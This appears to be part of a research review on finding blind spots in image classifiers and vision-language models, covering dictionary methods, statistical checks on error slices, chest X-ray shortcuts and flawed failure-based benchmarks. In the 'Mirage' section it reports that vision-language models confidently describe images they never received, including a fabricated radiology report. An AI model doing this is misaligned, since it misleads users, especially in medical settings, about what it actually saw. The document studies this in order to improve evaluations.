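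### The case for larger dictionaries

Peng and colleagues argue that the differences between dictionaries are less serious than they look. They prove that, if every embedding is a sum of a few basic features and certain other conditions hold, a dictionary that learns well will recover the most common features first, and a larger one will keep them and add rarer ones. Two dictionaries of different sizes would then differ without being inconsistent.

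The tests used two models that embed text, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. Some general features disappeared as the dictionaries grew but returned at still larger sizes, which suggests that feature splitting can be temporary.

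The results are encouraging, but about 30% of the features did not persist, and the experiments did not include images. If the theory also holds for vision, rare concepts enter the dictionary last, so a blind-spot search with a small dictionary would tend to miss the content that a generator or dataset is most likely to lack. Klotz and colleagues' results suggest that enlarging the dictionary can make its concepts less reliable, at least when the training set is small.

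Peng and colleagues' theory also conflicts with the Minkowski hypothesis. In their theory, embeddings are sums of a few independent features, so only one efficient dictionary can describe them exactly. Under the Minkowski hypothesis, embeddings are sums of regions, and several descriptions can fit them equally well. Both claims can be mathematically correct because they start from different assumptions about how a network forms its embeddings. It is still unclear which assumption better describes DINOv2.

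### Ways to reduce the risk

The archetypal constraint reduces instability between training runs, but two stable runs can still leave out the same concept. Training several dictionaries with different seeds and sizes and keeping only the findings that recur would remove some false alarms, but it would also discard a real finding if only one dictionary learned the rare concept involved.

Using several encoders protects against gaps that they don't share. A researcher could look for missing concepts separately in DINOv2 and CLIP and keep the findings from both. Requiring the encoders to agree would be stricter, but it would discard the concepts that only one of them records, which are the main benefit of using both. A universal SAE is less suited to finding those concepts because it favours shared ones.

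A simple classifier trained on a reference encoder's embeddings can test whether they preserve orientation, just as it could for CLIP. For DINOv2, a researcher could use 1,000 photographs of dogs and their mirror images, keeping each pair together in either the training or the test set. If accuracy on the test photographs were near 50%, failing to find a difference in direction with the same embeddings would be little evidence that none exists. Even if accuracy were high, a clustering algorithm or an SAE might still miss the difference.

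That test works only for properties somebody thought to check. To look for others, people could examine 300 randomly chosen images, each beside its nearest neighbour in the reference encoder's space, and note any difference that matters for the task. If they found none, the share of pairs with such a difference would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The check would still often miss rare properties. If a property appears in one image in 1,000, a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including it.

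## What blind-spot findings mean for evaluation practice

An embedding search can miss a blind spot if the reference encoder doesn't represent the visual feature that the errors share, and it can return a group of errors that arose by chance. A group that looks like a blind spot is therefore a reason to run a test on images that weren't used in the search.

### From a suspected slice to a claim

Suppose a classifier gets 5% of its test images wrong, and a search turns up a cluster of 50 street scenes with seven errors, or 14%. Most of the seven seem to show wet roads. As the earlier calculation showed, about one in 100 random clusters of this size would look this bad by chance. A researcher who wants to claim that the classifier does worse on wet roads could take these steps:

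1. Describe the property precisely enough that two people would sort the same images the same way. "Water or reflections on the road surface" is better than "bad weather".
2. Collect fresh images with and without the property from the same source. People should label the property without seeing the classifier's answers.
3. Measure the error rate in each group and calculate an interval for the difference.
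4. Repeat the search with a second reference encoder.
5. Report the difference, its interval, the number of images and where they came from.

To test whether a property such as a wet road causes errors, images with and without it need to come from the same source, because accuracy can also fall for unrelated reasons. A researcher who compared new wet-road photographs with the old test set could see a drop like the one on ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set for ImageNet, and mistake it for an effect of the wet roads.

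Checking a finding with a second encoder is much more important for generators than for classifiers, because a claim that a generator suppresses a concept usually rests on the embeddings themselves. Once people have labelled the photographs, a classifier's error rates don't depend on any embedding. A second encoder that fails to find the wet-road group therefore doesn't refute the measured gap, though it may show that the group mixes several properties.

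### What 200 fresh images can establish

If the two groups contain n₁ and n₂ images and have error rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. Suppose the researcher collects 100 photographs of wet roads and 100 of dry roads, and the classifier gets 14 of the wet-road photographs and 5 of the dry-road ones wrong. The gap in error rates is 9 percentage points with a standard error of 4.1, so the interval runs from about 1 to 17 points.

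This is some evidence that the classifier does worse on wet roads, but it doesn't establish how much worse. A gap of 1 point might not be worth fixing, while a gap of 17 points might be a reason to withdraw the classifier. The experiment could also easily have missed the gap if the true error rates were 14% and 5%, as the last column of the table assumes.

| Fresh images | 95% interval if the observed rates are 14% and 5% | Chance that the interval excludes zero |
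|---|---|---|
| 100 wet, 100 dry | 1.0 to 17.0 points | About 60% |
| 200 wet, 200 dry | 3.3 to 14.7 points | About 87% |
| 500 wet, 500 dry | 5.4 to 12.6 points | Over 99% |

The true gap is probably smaller than 9 points, because the search picked this cluster for its high error rate. If the true error rate on wet roads is 10%, an experiment with 200 images has only about a 27% chance of detecting the difference, so a negative result would be weak evidence that there is no gap. With eight errors on wet roads and five on dry ones, the interval for the difference would run from −3.8 to 9.8 points, which includes both no difference and the original 9-point gap.

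The researcher also cannot conclude from the 200 images that water causes the errors, because photographs of wet roads may be darker too. To separate the two explanations, the researcher would need images of wet and dry roads in similar light.

Even 100 examples can take a lot of work to find. If 1% of photographs show wet roads, someone has to look through about 10,000 photographs to find 100 that do. Searching with CLIP is faster, but it tends to return clear, typical views, which affected the results of Johnson and colleagues' user study.

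### Chest drains and ECG cables

*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) used a similar procedure on chest X-rays. Earlier studies had found that classifiers for collapsed lungs performed differently on men and women, even when the training data contained equal numbers of each. One of those studies had ruled out breast shadows as the explanation, but nobody knew the actual cause.

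Olesen and colleagues clustered X-rays by the classifier's own features, separately for patients with and without the disease. They ranked the clusters by the Brier score,

mean (p − y)²

where p is the predicted probability of disease and y is 1 if the patient has it and 0 otherwise. They recalculated each cluster's score on random resamples of its images and chose as the worst cluster one whose score stayed high across nearly all of them. This makes it harder for a small cluster to come top through a few unlucky errors.

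The best and worst clusters differed in how many patients had a chest drain. The classifier also gave higher probabilities of disease to patients with drains, regardless of their sex or whether they had the disease. In one of the two datasets, 23.0% of the men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women. When Olesen and colleagues equalised the share of men and women with drains in the test data, the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant.

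Drains therefore probably explain much of the gap between the sexes. The test doesn't show that they explain all of it, because a real difference might not reach statistical significance when only 972 X-rays in that dataset had labels for drains.

They repeated the search for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and noticed that ECG cables seemed to be visible more often in some clusters than in others. They labelled 100 X-rays from each of four clusters.

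| Patients | Cables visible in the worst cluster | Cables visible in the best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

This is what we would expect if the classifier treats cables as a sign of disease. The search also reduced the number of labels needed to 400. But those labels only describe clusters that the researchers had chosen by performance, so the next step would be to compare error rates on new X-rays with and without cables.

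### Slice results beside the average

A benchmark's overall error rate is a weighted average of the error rates on its slices:

e = Σₛ wₛeₛ

where wₛ is the share of images in slice s and eₛ is the error rate there. If wet roads make up 2% of a test set, error rates of 14% and 5% combine to 5.2%. In a city where 20% of the photographs show wet roads, the same classifier would have an error rate of 6.8%. A user can make this calculation only if the benchmark reports the slices separately.

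Each named slice also needs enough images. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) reports MMVP-VLM results but warns against interpreting the scores for single patterns, because each pattern has only 15 pairs and one pair changes the score by 6.67 points. To estimate an error rate of about 14% to within 5 points, a benchmark would need roughly 185 images in the slice.

*SABRE* (2026) follows better practice in its stress tests of six vision-language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It recalculates accuracy on 20,000 random resamples of the cases to get a 95% interval, and repeats one test with real photographs to check that the failures aren't caused by the generated images.

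### Tests built from one model's failures

Some benchmarks consist mainly of images that a particular model gets wrong. Suppose two classifiers each get 1,000 of 10,000 images wrong, and a researcher turns the first one's errors into a benchmark. The first classifier scores 0%. The second scores 50% if it makes half of the same errors, or 90% if its errors are unrelated. The benchmark makes the second classifier look much better, although the two were equally accurate on the original images. The scores also don't show that each classifier failed on only 10% of those images.

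Selecting images against a model can greatly lower its measured accuracy in practice. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) used features from the network EfficientNet-B7 to remove predictable images from ImageNet, and that network's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 63.5%. It was still the most accurate of the networks compared, so selecting images against a model doesn't always change its rank.

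In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found less stable rankings on language tasks. They filtered four datasets with each of 18 models. On one dataset, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking depended heavily on which model did the filtering. A model did especially badly when it and the filter came from the same pretrained model.

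The filtering also kept too many examples on which human annotators disagreed. Some of a model's apparent failures may therefore be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions. An image benchmark built from model errors could have the same problem, because a correct answer on a mislabelled photograph counts as an error.

Still, one model's failures can reveal a weakness that many models share. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that a ResNet-50 classifier got wrong. A new ResNet-50 scored only 2.17% on it, and pretraining on photographs of scenes didn't help. Other networks failed too. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) says that failures transfer if unseen models do not, on average, score significantly better than the model used to select the images. It reports that ImageNet-A's failures meet this criterion.

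Benchmark designers can make a benchmark less unfair to any one model by using several models to select the questions. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) built a set of 1,653 difficult questions on which each of ten model families averaged no more than 50%. It left out questions that almost every model failed, which may help to exclude questions with errors in the answer key. A newer Qwen model still beat an older one on this set, but its lead was only 62% as large as on the full pool. According to the paper, this figure partly reflects the selection, because Qwen's scores helped determine which questions qualified.

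### How failure-based tests age

Once a benchmark built from model failures is public, developers can train on similar examples or choose the training method that scores best on it. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, for example, uses MMVP to compare ways of improving CLIP. Later gains on such a benchmark may mean that models handle orientation or counting better in general, or only on its images.

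Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* how misleading a gain in benchmark score can be. They trained a vision-language model on 10,000 questions generated from the same templates as VSI-Bench, a benchmark about the size, number and position of objects in videos. Its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1, but its score without the videos also rose, from 25.9 to 44.7. Much of what it learned was evidently about the questions. For example, the answer to more than half of the counting questions was "2".

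A description of a slice is likely to stay useful longer than a fixed set of images. For example, researchers can collect new photographs of wet roads every year and run both old and new models on them. They should also repeat the original search on the new models, which may have different blind spots.

### High scores without images

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, tested how well vision-language models answer questions about images they never receive. It ran GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro on six benchmarks twice, once with the images or videos and once without, keeping the prompts otherwise the same. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the visual input. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

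The models often described the missing images in detail. GPT-5 wrote a structured radiology report with normal findings when asked about a chest X-ray that wasn't there. On 200 questions written for the study, all the models tested gave confident visual descriptions more than 60% of the time on average.

The study calculates the share of accuracy kept as

accuracy without images / accuracy with images

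This includes correct answers that a model could get by guessing. Someone who flips a coin on yes-or-no questions scores 50%, which would be 71% of the accuracy of a model that scores 70% with the images. A fairer measure subtracts the guessing rate g from both accuracies:

(accuracy without images − g) / (accuracy with images − g)

The difference is large for MedXpertQA-MM, which has 2,000 medical questions with five options each, so g is 20%. The accuracies without images in this table come from the study's counts of correct answers.

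| Model | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept after subtracting guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

The effect is still substantial after the correction, but the headline figure overstates how much of the models' advantage over guessing remains without images. The counts for Gemini-3-Pro also conflict with the study's claim that every model scored more without images than it gained from adding them. In these counts, the model scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points from adding them. The counts may come from a separate run.

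In another experiment, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays with the images removed. On a held-out test, it outperformed all the vision-language models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Many of the answers must therefore have been predictable from the text of the questions.

A model that can answer a question from the text alone may still use the image when it has one, so these results don't prove that the models ignore images. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that a single answer doesn't show whether the model used the image, so it compares each model's answers with and without the image.

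### Adding a no-image control

Benchmark designers should run a no-image control before they attribute success or failure to vision. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 left-or-right questions wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer to 35 of those 40 without the photographs, language bias is a likely cause of those errors. A model that guessed at random without the photographs would repeat only about 20 of the 40 wrong answers.

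A control that tells the model the image is missing can underestimate how much the model gets from the text. GPT-5.1 did worse on most types of question when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) also tests blank images, unrelated images and wrong images of a similar kind. The last of these may be the most demanding control, because the model still receives a plausible picture.

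MMVP's paired scoring partly builds in this control, since a model that gave its usual answer without looking would get every pair wrong.

A simple no-image test also misses patterns that a model could learn later. To look for these, Brown and colleagues train a text-only model on four fifths of a benchmark's questions and answers and test it on the rest. They repeat this until they have tested every question.

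| Benchmark | Text-only score before training | Text-only score after training |
|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 |

MMStar and VSI-Bench looked equally safe before training, but VSI-Bench contained many more patterns for a model to learn. Training barely changed the score on MMMU, a collection of academic questions, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of them correctly without images, probably because it already knew the relevant facts.

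Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks and changed the models' ranking on two of them. But if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be correct on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), so the method also removes many sound questions.

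The cleaned benchmarks are also tests built from models' failures. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with up to five options per question, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after cleaning, which is worse than random guessing. The remaining questions probably include many whose wording suggests a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues therefore use the cleaned benchmarks only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

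Removing questions at random is a useful comparison for targeted filtering. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench's questions with filters aimed at predictable answers. For the model they had trained on similar questions, the gap between scores with and without video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. When they removed the same number of questions at random, the gap stayed at 12.4 points on average.

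### Retraining on a discovered slice

Chen and colleagues ran HiBug2 on KITTI, a driving dataset, and found between 2,014 and 4,808 error slices for each of four detectors. Collecting new images for thousands of overlapping slices would be impractical, so an engineer would have to combine them into a much shorter list of hypotheses.

Yan and colleagues tested their tool with six researchers and engineers who worked on driver assistance and automated driving, but the test used everyday photographs instead of driving data. Some of the apparent errors were labeling mistakes. In one case, the detector had found a car that the annotator missed. Retraining on such examples without correcting the labels could make a detector worse.

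Where the labels are sound, targeted images can help improve a model. Besides the gains in classification and detection described earlier, Chen and colleagues improved a human pose estimation model with 1,240 images chosen by slice. Its average precision on a separate test set rose from 0.822 to 0.839, compared with 0.829 for the same number of random images.

Results for individual slices can be less consistent. Yan and colleagues compared three training sets for their person detector. One was the original data, and the other two contained images chosen by their similarity to the slices' images or to the slices' descriptions. The set chosen by description gave the largest gain on five of the eight slices for precision, and on five for recall. For each measure, one of the other two sets did at least as well on the remaining three slices.

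Fixing a blind spot can also cause new errors elsewhere. Suppose retraining lowers the error rate on 200 photographs of wet roads from 14% to 8%, which removes 12 errors. If the error rate on the other 9,800 photographs rises from 5.0% to 5.2%, that adds about 20. The retrained classifier makes more errors overall, but it could still be preferable if errors on wet roads are more dangerous.

There is some evidence that fixing one weakness can make a model worse elsewhere. Adding DINOv2's features to LLaVA-1.5 improved its MMVP score but made it worse at answering questions about text in images. Olesen and colleagues warn that methods for equalising performance between groups often lower the better group's results. They argue that knowing the cause of a gap allows a more specific repair, such as training the classifier not to rely on chest drains. The team should retest every named slice after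 retraining, since the average can improve while some slices get worse.

### The case for field tests

One could object that tests under real conditions are more useful than searches in an embedding space. A hospital needs to know how often a classifier is wrong for its own patients and scanners. Unlike an embedding search, testing the classifier on the next 2,000 suitable patients gives a direct estimate, with each kind of case appearing about as often as it does in practice.

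*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) objects to clustering in a network's embedding space, calling it a "technical paradox" because training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, including differences in how the images were taken. If such a difference causes errors, the embeddings may barely record it. A separate encoder could help, but its training may have encouraged it to ignore the same difference.

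Field tests can also miss rare causes of error. If one patient in 1,000 has a property that causes errors, a test on 2,000 patients has about a 14% chance of including nobody with it. Field tests also don't explain the errors they find. Hospital records might reveal a gap between men and women, but according to the same paper, they often omit characteristics of the image. In Olesen and colleagues' study, clustering pointed to chest drains as an explanation for a gap that other researchers had already measured.

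A field test is therefore the better basis for deciding whether to use a classifier, while an embedding search can help evaluators choose what the test should include. If a search identified chest drains as a possible problem, a hospital could test the classifier on 200 patients with drains and 200 without. It could then estimate the overall error rate by weighting each group's error rate by that group's share of the hospital's patients.
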